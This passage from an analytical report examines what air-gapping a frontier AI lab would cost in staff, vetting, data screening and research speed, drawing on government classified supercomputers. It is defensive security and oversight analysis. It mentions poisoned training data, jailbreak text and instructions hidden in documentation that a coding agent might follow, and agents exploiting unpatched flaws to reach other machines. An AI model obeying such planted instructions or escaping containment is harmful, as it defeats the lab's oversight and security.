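Failed parts may also still hold secrets. Storage drives are the clearest case, since they can contain checkpoints and therefore the weights. GPU memory loses its contents without power, but a GPU board also has small permanent memory chips for firmware and keys, and a thief could study the board's defences. The draft sets no rule for failed parts, but a lab that followed its general approach would probably destroy anything with permanent memory, and perhaps whole boards, instead of returning them. The lab would then have to buy a new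 board where IBM could have had the old one repaired, and the manufacturer could not find out why the part failed.

### Who may touch the machines

The draft standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, must have a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the lab must log everything they do.

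The highest level is meant for people who look after the weights, but the entry rule also applies it to people who change cables. A technician who replaces a fan must either pass the same vetting as a weight custodian or be escorted by one. A supplier's visit could occupy two SenL-5 employees, because the visitor presumably doesn't count as one of the two authorised people. The same applies to electricians and cooling engineers, so repairing the facility faults in ByteDance's tickets would also take up escorts' time.

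Candidates at every level fill in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", modelled on the background form for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the candidate and their references. The lab rescreens SenL-5 staff every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for staff at the lowest level, and intensively monitors their use of sensitive systems. Obligations accumulate as the level rises, and include reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs from SenL-3, notice of travel from SenL-4, and restrictions after leaving the company at SenL-5.

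The two-person rule makes it harder for one bribed technician to plant a device or pocket a drive, but it can't stop two who work together. For commands that need two people's approval, the NIST text that the draft builds on suggests rotating the duty to reduce this risk. A lab could rotate its repair teams too if it had enough vetted staff. The draft requires only that two people be present, so in a hall with thousands of servers they could follow the rule without being able to see each other. A careful lab would make them work side by side.

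### How many technicians a site needs

The draft gives no headcounts, but a rough estimate is possible from failure rates:

repairs per day = devices × yearly failure rate / 365

person-hours per day = repairs per day × hours per repair × 2

The factor of two applies if both technicians work on the same repair. On Vela, about 2% of servers crashed from hardware failures in an average month, or about 24% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would need 12,500 × 0.24 / 365, or about eight repairs a day. If each repair takes two hours, technicians working in pairs would spend about 33 person-hours a day on them.

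Filling one post round the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 of them. If each employee also spends six weeks a year on holiday, sick or in training, they work about 1,840 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the number rises to 4.8. Keeping two people on duty at all times therefore takes nine or ten employees.

The next table also assumes that each employee provides about five hours of work per calendar day. Its highest failure rate is about 0.3 failures per GPU per year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives this rate from the Titan supercomputer's record between 2012 and 2019.

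| Failure rate | Repairs per day | Employees at 2 hours per repair | Employees at 8 hours per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela, average month (2% of servers) | 8 | 7 | 26 |
| Vela, worst case (5% of servers a month) | 21 | 16 | 65 |
| Titan (0.3 per GPU per year) | 82 | 65 | 261 |

The Vela rates are probably too low, because they include only crashes of a whole server. A dead network port or a single faulty GPU often leaves the server running but still needs a repair. The Titan rate is probably too high for modern equipment, since Titan's later replacement GPUs lasted longer. It is similar to the interruption rates people now use, such as the one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours (0.35 per GPU per year) that Nanos and colleagues assume for good providers, but a reboot fixes many interruptions without a technician.

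Meta's figures don't narrow the range much. The 32,000-GPU run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 12,500 servers would have 29 interruptions a day, about 22 of them hardware-related, which is close to the middle row of the table. But Salpekar and colleagues' estimate of a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs comes to 80 a day.

The repair times are assumptions. In one scenario, Nanos and colleagues assume that a weaker provider takes eight hours to complete the physical repair of a server, which would include waiting as well as work. Two hours may be too long for a memory module and too short for a GPU board. The table is also based on technicians spending every working hour on repairs, with no time for passing through security, fetching parts or keeping records. It leaves out guards, network engineers and the people who run the cooling.

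At the lowest failure rate, the repairs need only seven employees, fewer than the nine or ten it takes to keep a pair on duty. A lab with enough spare servers could avoid night shifts and let repairs wait until morning. The number of spares it needs depends on how long each repair takes from start to finish:

servers out of service = repairs per day × days per repair

If inspections and approvals stretched the average repair to two weeks, about 115 of the 12,500 servers (0.9%) would be out of service at the average Vela rate, and about 1,150 (9%) at the Titan rate. For comparison, *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that an average of 3.8% of servers were faulty at any one time in a 160-day record of 2,880 GPUs. Cui and colleagues projected that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. Newer rack-sized machines could need more, since Nanos and colleagues count 64 GPUs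 as lost when one fails, compared with eight in an ordinary server.

A lab that wanted as few visits as possible could leave broken servers in place and send in a team every three months. By then about 6% of the servers would have failed at Vela's average rate, or about 14% at its worst rate, and the lab would be paying for that idle hardware.

An isolated site could also retire troublesome machines early. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines in a cluster of thousands of GPUs were more likely to fail if they had failed before, even after repair. The cluster's engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults. If those rates refer to servers, a new cluster of 12,500 would start with 250 failures a day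 and eventually have 12 or 13. An isolated site would then need the most technicians in its first months, when the fewest are likely to have passed vetting.

### Finding vetted technicians

The draft also gives no figures for pay or for how long vetting takes. Vetting time matters because the task force's target for switching to level 5 is six months. If vetting and training took longer, a lab would have to start both before it knew whether it would need the technicians. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards, but these might require more escorts when escorts are scarcest.

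Replacing people who leave also takes planning. The number of candidates in vetting at any time equals the number hired per year multiplied by the vetting time in years. Suppose a site has 65 technicians, a fifth leave each year, and vetting takes nine months. The site would need 13 recruits a year and would have about ten people in vetting at any time, none of whom could enter the Red Zone alone. The turnover rate and vetting time are illustrative.

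Government sites already employ cleared technicians, and a lab would probably try to recruit them. But the draft replaces government clearances with its own SenL-5 clearance, so these recruits might still have to go through the lab's clearance process. The lab would presumably have to pay enough to make up for the monitoring and the limits on second jobs and later employment. Nanos and colleagues assume $200,000 per engineer in their cost model, but that figure is for people who set up and debug rented clusters, and it includes nothing for vetting or for work in a sealed building.

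Private vetting may also be inadequate against the most capable states, because a lab can use only the sources that a private company may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues list this as one of their main open questions. They have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also question whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. They suggest that labs may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

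## Isolated computing that governments already use

The US nuclear weapons laboratories run very large computers on classified networks, and they already employ cleared staff that a private lab would struggle to find. Public documents usually describe these networks as "classified" rather than "air-gapped". The difference matters because a classified network can link several sites through encryption, as the draft SL5 Standard would allow an AI lab to do.

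### El Capitan, from open network to classified network

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs simulations that help the US maintain its nuclear weapons. It led the Top500 ranking of supercomputers from November 2024 until June 2026, when a Chinese machine overtook it. The laboratory says El Capitan has 46,080 AMD processors, each combining a CPU and a GPU, in 90 cabinets, with a peak power of 36 megawatts. Top500's *November 2025* (2025) lists a measured power draw of 29.7 megawatts.

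That is nearly three times as many processors as Meta used to train Llama 3. Livermore puts the machine's peak speed at 18.2 exaflops, or 18.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Meta needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3 model, and its GPUs achieved roughly 40% of their peak speed. At the same efficiency, El Capitan would take:

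3.8 × 10²⁵ / (0.4 × 18.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.2 million seconds, or about 60 days

This rough estimate suggests that a government already has a classified machine big enough to train a leading 2024 model, though adapting the training software to different chips would take work. A training run ten times larger would take about 20 months, which is too slow for a company competing at the frontier.

Livermore uses El Capitan mainly for simulation, although its acceptance tests included software for training neural networks. According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), the manufacturer, HPE, delivered the first computing hardware in March 2024 and finished installing it in May. Administrators got access in June, and the first users then worked on the machine while it was on an unclassified part of the laboratory's network. Livermore formally accepted the machine in October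 and moved it to the classified network in March 2025.

The laboratory therefore had about nine months to test the machine before isolating it. The manufacturer's engineers could work on it before it held any nuclear secrets, and scientists could run large unclassified programs to find faults. An AI lab could do the same with a new cluster, but it would need to check the hardware and reinstall the software before disconnecting the cluster, because anything an attacker had planted during testing would otherwise remain on it.

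Livermore also keeps a smaller machine, Tuolumne, on the unclassified network. It has 4,608 processors, a tenth as many as El Capitan, and uses the same kinds of processor, network and storage. Staff can therefore test software updates and reproduce many faults on Tuolumne without taking anything out of the classified machine, and suppliers' engineers can help without entering the classified area. Faults that appear only at full scale would still be hard to reproduce. Lablup, for example, found a storage problem with 60 servers that did not appear with four.

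El Capitan still depends on outside software. Its operating system, which the three weapons laboratories share, is based on Red Hat's commercial version of Linux. LeGendre and Bertsch write that the developers continue to work with Red Hat and other users of the AMD chips to adapt it. Livermore also provides its own tools for building programs, which correct common mistakes and work around known bugs. Similar in-house expertise would help an isolated AI lab fix some problems without waiting for a supplier's update to be brought across the air gap.

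The hardware and system software had a budget of $600 million, according to The Next Platform. Before delivery, it also estimated that the machine could use $250 million or more of electricity over its life, assuming a price of $1 per watt per year. At that price, the measured draw would cost about $30 million annually. Neither the budget nor the electricity estimate includes the building, guards or staff, which would account for much of the extra cost of isolation.

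The Next Platform expected delivery in 2023 and full production in the second quarter of 2024, so the machine entered classified service at least nine months late. The first hardware had already arrived late, so the air gap did not cause the delay. For an AI lab, any time spent moving and securing a cluster would add to ordinary delays like this one.

### Carrying OpenAI's weights to Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico runs a commercial AI model on Venado, a classified supercomputer. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips that each combine a CPU and a GPU, and 920 with only CPUs. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says it always planned to move Venado to a secure network after an initial period of open science. Researchers first used it to study materials, disease and the energy grid. Since the move in 2025, they have used it for classified research on subjects such as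 how plutonium ages.

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado with Microsoft's help. The agreement offered about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

In May, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Carrying the weights was practical because even a few terabytes fit on a handful of drives.

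It is less clear whether the briefcases crossed an air gap. Keating dates Venado's move to the secure network to August, while the laboratory's 28 August announcement says only that the move happened "earlier this year". If Keating's date is right, Venado was still on a more open network when the weights arrived in May, and the armed escort was there to protect them on the journey. Any new version delivered after the move would have to cross into the classified network.

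Los Alamos only runs o3, which OpenAI trained elsewhere, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A tenth of Venado's GPUs would make a group of 256, and nacicankaya estimated that a group of that size could output 385,000 tokens per second. If o3 ran at the same speed, all 15,000 scientists could use it at once and each receive about 26 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. The real speed could be much lower, because OpenAI has not published o3's size. Only people with the right clearance can use a classified machine.

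Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Keating that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming and that people became dependent on it surprisingly quickly. An isolated copy of a model can evidently be very useful. But Los Alamos needs a delivery only when it wants a new model, whereas a lab developing a model has to bring in code and data all the time.

A commercial lab would also have to move finished weights out of isolation. OpenAI's model was moved into isolation at Los Alamos and can stay there permanently, so its delivery doesn't test how to move weights out safely.

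### Classified cloud regions

Government agencies can also rent isolated computing. Cloud providers divide their data centres into regions that run largely independently, and some regions serve only government customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell isolated cloud services to defence and intelligence agencies. Inside a government region, different customers' virtual machines may still run on the same physical servers, as in a commercial cloud.

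Amazon Web Services (AWS) has three types of government region. AWS Top Secret and AWS Secret hold classified information, while GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work. All three are physically and logically separated from the commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. But customers can reach GovCloud over the internet, so it is not air-gapped and is a poor model for an isolated training cluster.

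In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across the three types of region. Customers could use Amazon's and Nvidia's AI chips and a service for training and customising models, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025).

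The total is 36 times El Capitan's peak power, but it covers many customers and an unspecified number of sites, and Amazon did not say how much would be classified. If a quarter were classified, that would be about 325 megawatts, or nine times El Capitan's peak. If that capacity were spread over several locations or reserved for different agencies, it could not train a frontier model as quickly as a single site of the same size.

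The announcement does not show how much isolation adds to the price. Spending of up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts works out to at most about $38 billion per gigawatt, but that covers both classified and unclassified capacity. It would be useful to compare the price of the same chips for the same length of time in a classified and a commercial region, though the difference would also reflect the provider's profit and differences in demand.

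Staff have to bring each software release into a disconnected region, check it and install it, as they do with firmware at an isolated cluster. Many cloud services also rely on other services or fetch software from the internet, so engineers have to supply local copies of those dependencies. New services therefore tend to arrive later than in the commercial cloud, and some may not be worth moving.

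Replacing AI models is another source of delay. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on using the company's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in early March 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to supply a replacement for classified systems. On 10 September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change therefore took more than six months, although the work in Maven, a major military software system, had moved months earlier.

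Isolation was probably only part of the reason. Other military contractors had built Anthropic's models into their products, and each new supplier needed a contract. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reached agreements in May with seven companies for AI on its classified networks. Michael wanted several suppliers partly because the leading model could change every month. An agency that takes six months to replace a model would often be using an outdated one.

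Access to a recent model doesn't guarantee fast work. One US official told Vincent that a task taking 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, including access for other software and the ability to build agents. This is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil is unclassified, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure how much an air gap slows work. It does suggest that an isolated lab would need to bring in the tools around a model as well as its weights. GenAI.mil may already be gaining some of the missing features, since its team was teaching sailors to build agents in July.

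### Plans to train on classified data

Until 2026, the Pentagon used language models to process classified documents but did not train them on those documents. In March, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The government would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with a clearance would see it only in rare cases.

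The Pentagon planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. By September, GenAI.mil offered models tuned for government use, but the platform was unclassified, so this does not show that training on classified data had begun.

The plan matches an AI lab's needs more closely than Venado does, because the weights would change inside the isolated site. It is still much easier than developing a frontier model there. The company would bring a trained model and only have to adapt it, which normally takes a small fraction of the original computing. The data could also come from the government's own classified networks, so less would have to cross the air gap.

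Training would create a new security problem because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. It could reveal surveillance reports or battlefield assessments to someone not cleared to read them. The government would therefore have to treat the new weights as classified and keep them inside the site. The site would be simpler to run because no finished model would have to leave, but the company could not use the improved model for its other customers.

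### How a commercial lab differs

Government machines are small by the standards of frontier AI. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that leads the Top500 list, uses 42 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, put SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026.

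| Site | Size | Network | Work on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 46,080 processors, 36 MW peak | Classified since March 2025 | Mainly runs simulations |
| Venado | 2,560 GPUs | Classified since 2025 | Runs OpenAI's o3 |
| Amazon's government expansion | Nearly 1.3 GW planned | Classified and unclassified regions | Tools to train and run models |
| Colossus 2 | About 946 MW | Commercial | Frontier AI |

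Colossus 2 has about 26 times El Capitan's peak electrical power. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch figures that put the combined computing power of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at the equivalent of 2.12 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is 46 times El Capitan's total if each of its processors counts as one H100. The real difference is probably larger, because Livermore's speed figures suggest that each processor is worth less than half an H100 for AI training.

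This doesn't rule out a large isolated site. Adding chips doesn't fundamentally change the walls, doors and network rules. But the site would need far more technicians, spare parts and deliveries, and there is no public evidence from government machines on whether vetting and inspection can keep up at that scale.

Weapons scientists also differ from AI researchers in using some programs for many years and moving them from one supercomputer to the next. One program, Ares, ran on El Capitan's predecessor, Sierra, and achieved four times the throughput on El Capitan with half as many servers. The laboratories can prepare such a program on an unclassified machine and then use it for a long time, so it suits an air gap far better than AI researchers' constantly changing code.

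The laboratories can choose users who already have clearances. A commercial lab would have to vet researchers it had hired without requiring clearances, including people from other countries. If it cleared only a few, the others would have to work on weaker models outside the cluster, and every result they needed from the protected models would have to pass a review.

Government experience is also a limited guide to containing AI agents. The classified networks mainly have to stop spies and disloyal employees. Scientists on Venado can query a model, but a frontier lab may have thousands of agents writing and running their own code, sometimes to find security flaws. The lab therefore can't assume that everything inside the boundary is trustworthy.

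The biggest commercial difference may be the pace of spending. The Next Platform expected El Capitan to stay in service until 2030, which suits a laboratory with a long-term mission and no customers to lose. Epoch found in February 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it almost 100-fold in five years. An AI lab that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep adding isolated capacity or building new sites, each needing years of preparation, while its competitors could use the same chips as soon as an ordinary data centre was ready.

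## What an air gap does to research speed

An air gap slows research before and between training runs, when researchers install software, fetch data, fix errors and decide what to try next. Once a run has its code and data, it goes as fast on an isolated cluster as on a connected one. Nobody appears to have published a controlled measurement of the delay, either for AI labs or for the defence programmers who have long worked on isolated networks. Estimates therefore have to rely on the steps of the work, the rules in the draft SL5 Standard and the opinions of people who have worked offline.

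### One researcher's day

On a connected cluster, a researcher who wants to test a change to a reinforcement learning method can have the experiment running by lunchtime. She logs in from home. Her code needs a new package, so she uses one command to download it, along with everything it relies on, from a public repository. She downloads a set of maths problems from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. When the first run crashes, she pauses the program at the line that failed, looks at the values in memory, changes something and tries again, perhaps twenty times in an hour. When she doesn't understand an error message, she pastes it into an AI assistant hosted by another company.

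On a network built to the draft standard, the same morning would look like this:

| Step | On the isolated network | What she may wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | She travels to a Red Zone office and leaves her phone outside | Identity checks, and an escort if she lacks the top clearance |
| Install a package | She takes it from the lab's internal copy of the repository | If it is missing, the next delivery and its screening |
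| Pull a dataset | She takes it from internal storage | If it is missing, the next delivery, screening and perhaps a human reviewer |
| Debug | She works as before on less sensitive models, but not on protected weights | Testing and signing of each change |
| Ask an AI assistant | She uses a model that runs inside the network | Nothing, if the lab has installed a good one |

The escort rule for technicians could be a bigger obstacle than the commute. It would cover researchers too, because every desk with access to the network is in a Red Zone. The lab would have to give its researchers a clearance meant for custodians of the weights, or have someone accompany them all day. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that about 1,000 people at a leading US lab could interact with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. Few of them could start work on the isolated network until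 the lab had vetted them.

The ban on cameras and microphones also prevents colleagues at two sites from holding a video call at their desks. They can exchange text and files over the encrypted link, or hold the call in an ordinary meeting room and avoid discussing anything protected.

The wait for a missing package depends on how often deliveries go in. If staff carry in approved files once a day, a request made at a random time waits half a day on average, plus the time for screening. If the package needs another one that the lab doesn't have, the researcher has to repeat the process. Three missing packages, discovered one after another, could turn a one-minute installation into three days. A sensible import system would work out the full list of required packages outside and bring them in together.

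A rough formula for the waiting is:

days of waiting per week = requests per week × share missing inside × days per delivery

If a researcher requested ten items a week, one in twenty was missing, and each missing item took two days to deliver, she would wait an average of one day a week. If only one in a hundred was missing, she would wait a fifth of a day. These numbers are illustrative, and she could often do something else while waiting.

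### Keeping the inside up to date

A lab can cut most of these waits by keeping a mirror, a local copy of a public package repository. Copying the entire repository would make almost any package available immediately, but would also bring in a lot of code that nobody at the lab has examined. A mirror of only approved packages is safer but leaves more requests unmet. Both kinds go out of date between updates, which matters because researchers often want a package released last week.

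Drivers and other low-level software are harder to update because their versions have to match. A new release of the software used to write AI models may need a newer compiler, which may need a newer chip driver. On a connected cluster, an administrator can download a missing piece. An isolated lab would do better to assemble the full set on a test cluster outside, as Livermore can with Tuolumne, and bring it in once it works.

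Training data is bulky but fairly easy to plan for, because a lab usually knows weeks ahead that it will need the data. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives, though video takes far more space. Small datasets for a single experiment are harder to plan for, because a researcher may not know she needs one until the previous experiment has failed.

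Software documentation is easy to overlook when planning an air-gapped cluster. Many projects publish theirs only as a website, with no convenient download, and a saved copy may lack a useful search function. Keyword search also helps only people who know the right keyword. A language model inside the network can often identify what someone is looking for from a description, but it needs current documentation for libraries that are obscure or newer than its training data. The offline copies of the web that labs use to train agents could also help researchers look up documentation.

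The lab also has to keep bringing in security fixes. An outside attacker has fewer ways to exploit an unpatched flaw on an isolated network, but an agent running experiments inside could still use the flaw to get into other machines.

### Screening what comes in

Thiergart and colleagues want the lab to receive all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems. The process has several steps:

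1. The data arrives and stays in the staging area.
2. Automated detectors look for adversarial content. This includes training examples planted to corrupt a model (poisoning), text meant to make a model ignore its rules (jailbreaks) and inputs altered to make it err.
3. Data that passes can go to the internal systems.
4. Data that the detectors flag, cannot process or find ambiguous goes into quarantine for human review.
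5. The lab keeps samples of any attacks to improve its detectors, and records which version screened each item so that it can scan old data again.

The screening applies to anything a model might read, including code, configuration files, images and audio, whatever its intended use. Software documentation needs checking, for example, because a coding agent might follow instructions hidden in it.

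Thiergart and colleagues don't make clear how much data a person must review. In their overview, all data stays in the staging area until it has passed both automated detection and human review. Their detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data, and let the lab review a sample if it is large enough to check that the detectors work. The difference is enormous for training data, because a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 500 million hours to read ten trillion tokens.

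Under the detailed rules, the work is:

hours of review = documents × share flagged × share reviewed × minutes each / 60

Suppose the ten trillion tokens are in ten billion documents, the detectors flag one document in a thousand, and a reviewer spends a minute on each flagged document. Reviewing all the quarantined documents would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 90 people. Reviewing 1% of them would take one person most of a year. The lab could throw away the rest, because losing a thousandth of its training text would hardly matter.

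It can't treat software the same way. If the detectors flag a package that a researcher needs, she has to wait until someone clears it or find another way to do the job. A lab that wanted to keep research moving would put its best reviewers on code and have them aim to finish each review in hours, not days.

The last step, moving approved data inside, also affects the wait. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify whether a person or an automatic device does this. Having a person carry the data in would satisfy NIST's definition of an air gap, but every request would have to wait for the next trip. A one-way link could deliver a package minutes after it passed screening, but this would require an automated connection to the staging area.

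All this effort may still fail to catch a skilled attacker. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting adversarial content is still an open research problem and that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. They require labs to invest in better detection but do not know whether the breakthroughs will come. They also worry that an attacker could plant matching attacks in software and training data.

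If the lab makes its detectors stricter, they will flag more harmless files and researchers will wait longer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using the strictest settings for high-risk material, such as training data and the code that runs the infrastructure. That is a reasonable way to limit the delay, though an attacker could respond by hiding something in material that gets a lighter check.

### Strict rules for the weights, looser rules around them

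Thiergart and colleagues try to preserve research speed by applying the strictest rules to only a small part of the network. Interactive coding is banned in weight enclaves, so a researcher can't pause a program there and change it as she goes. If testing and signing each change took half an hour, twenty changes would mean ten hours of waiting. The draft gives no estimate of the real time, which would depend on how much of the testing the lab could automate.

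Researchers can run code that has not been through full human review in the surrounding SL5 Network, so they could debug interactively there on a small, less sensitive model and then submit the finished program to the enclave. This should catch most ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong file name or two tables of numbers whose dimensions don't match. It will miss faults that appear only with the full model, such as running out of memory or training that becomes unstable at large scale.

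The restriction would probably do the most harm to interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings to explain its behavior. Researchers need direct access to the weights, and they often decide what to measure next only after seeing the last result. The lab could sign a general measuring tool once and let researchers change its settings without writing new code, but making the tool more flexible would also make it more like the interactive environment that the rule forbids. The cap on data leaving the enclave would also limit how much of the model's internal activity researchers could copy out to study.

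AI agents running experiments in the wider network have no commute and need no escort, so they would wait mainly for missing software and data. But with a fixed delivery time, faster agents would lose more work during each wait. An agent that did a week of human work in an hour would lose 24 weeks' worth by waiting a day for a package, unless it had other work to do.

### The case for starting early

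Yonatan Cale, who worked for about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network, thinks AI labs should do their engineering on one to protect their research methods as well as their weights. Cale says working this way is annoying and reduces productivity, but considers it workable and thinks a lab could make it much more comfortable. This is one person's opinion, and although it comes from first-hand experience, Cale was not developing frontier AI models.

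In *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, Cale proposes work that a lab could begin before it disconnects anything. It could lay extra network cables and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they visit and look for a substitute for each one. For example, the lab could download Wikipedia, and people who want social media could have a separate personal computer.

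Cale also suggests testing security tools while people can still reject them. The lab might ask engineers to request access to the weights through GitHub's system for reviewing code changes. If they found this too cumbersome, they could go back to their usual method while the security team worked on something better. In an emergency, the lab would have to impose whatever tool it could produce quickly.

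A lab that started early could also let people work from home for the time being and experiment with secure offices closer to where they live, while one that waited for a crisis would probably ban working from home.

This argument is convincing about the preparations. They require some money and attention, and most would be useful even if the lab never built a full air gap. But Cale's claim of "minimal impact on developer productivity" is about the preparations, and working on the finished network would still be slower.

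Some objections to Cale's view have little to do with speed. One is that employees who change jobs can take secrets with them. Cale replies that people in the Israeli military didn't reveal what was on their isolated network because they understood why secrecy mattered. Another is that a focus on secret methods could give labs an excuse to tell the public less about what they are doing.

### How much depends on AI tools

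A more direct reply to Cale is that an air gap will become a bigger disadvantage as AI tools improve. An Anthropic engineer could keep using Claude, because Anthropic can run it inside the air gap. But she might lose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, unless Anthropic made a deal to install it there. A lab that relied on ten such products would need ten deals and enough computers to run all the products.

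AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, offers a way to put rough numbers on this. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" describes how much faster a lab improves its algorithms with AI than without. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time it spends waiting for experiments. If m is the multiplier, a lab that gave up all its AI tools would lose this share of its speed:

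1 − 1 / m

Dean's forecast, which accompanies the scenario, assigns these multipliers to a fictional leading US company:

| Date | Multiplier | Speed lost without any AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 5% |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 23% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 50% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 96% |

The multipliers are guesses, and in July 2025 the scenario's median date for AI that can match the best human programmers moved back by a year and a half. The multipliers also cover only algorithms, which the scenario credits with about half of AI progress, the other half coming from more computing power.

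Still, the table shows why a frontier lab wouldn't leave its AI tools outside. It would run its own best model on the isolated network, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, and lose only the extra speed that the best mixture of tools would have given it on a connected network. If its own model doubled the speed of research and the best mixture multiplied it by 2.2, isolation would make research 9% slower. A lab with a weaker model would lose more, so isolation could favour whichever company was already ahead.

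### OpenAI's offline systems

OpenAI had moved some of its work offline by July 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that cited several people close to the company. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* relays reporting that the security effort began in 2024 and accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI denied that the changes were a response to a specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

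Accounts of the report differ on how isolated the systems were. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes computers that never connect to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes internal systems that stay offline unless they are explicitly approved to connect, which is logical isolation. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks its being watched* (2025) describes both proprietary technology on offline computers and a separate rule that blocks outside connections by default. If that is right, OpenAI may have had a few air-gapped systems alongside a much larger connected network.

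The Hugging Face break-in, a year after the changes, showed that agents could still run code on some connected machines. In August 2026, OpenAI was still building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access across its research infrastructure.

None of these accounts measures how the 2025 changes affected research. The effect of going offline would be hard to isolate anyway, because OpenAI also restricted who could discuss what. During the development of o1, only employees cleared for the project could talk about it in shared offices. Being unable to ask a nearby colleague for help may slow a researcher as much as being unable to search the web.

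### Estimates of the slowdown

OpenAI estimates that continuously monitoring its models will take about 20% more computing power than the monitored work alone, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. eWeek calls this a fifth of a cluster, but monitoring would use only a sixth even if OpenAI monitored everything, because the total computing power would also grow by 20%. OpenAI also stops any flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An isolated lab running powerful agents would probably need similar monitoring, so any slowdown from the air gap would add to the slowdown from monitoring.

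Dean's forecast estimates how much sabotage slows AI research, but gives no figure for the effect of the air gap itself. By December 2027 in the forecast, US cyberattacks slow the leading Chinese AI project by 40%, and Chinese attacks slow the US company by 5%. An air gap might therefore save time by keeping saboteurs out, but the forecast has the Chinese project slowed by 40% even though its researchers have already moved to an air-gapped site.

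Moving to the new system would also take time. Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5. Of 27 people polled at a security workshop in November 2024, 15 thought a US government effort with a budget of more than $100 billion could not bring an entire frontier project to level 5 in under six months, 6 thought it could, and 6 were neutral. This small poll is weak evidence, but it casts doubt on the task force's aim of a six-month switch, at least for a lab that had not prepared.

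For the daily work after the switch, a simple calculation shows what the total slowdown depends on. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes to work affected by the air gap, and k the number of times longer that work takes. The project's new length, relative to the old one, is:

1 − w + w × k

If a tenth of the work takes twice as long, a ten-month project takes 11 months. If a fifth takes three times as long, the project takes 14 months. If a fifth takes 12 times as long, as in the US official's comparison of Claude at home with government systems, the project takes 32 months. The last case illustrates the risk of poor tools more than it predicts the actual delay. These figures assume that people can't do other work while they wait.

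A lab could measure both w and k before committing to an air gap. Cale's log of websites would show how often researchers needed something from outside. The lab could then pick a few teams at random, give them only the internal copies and an internal model for a month, and compare their progress with that of teams that stayed connected.

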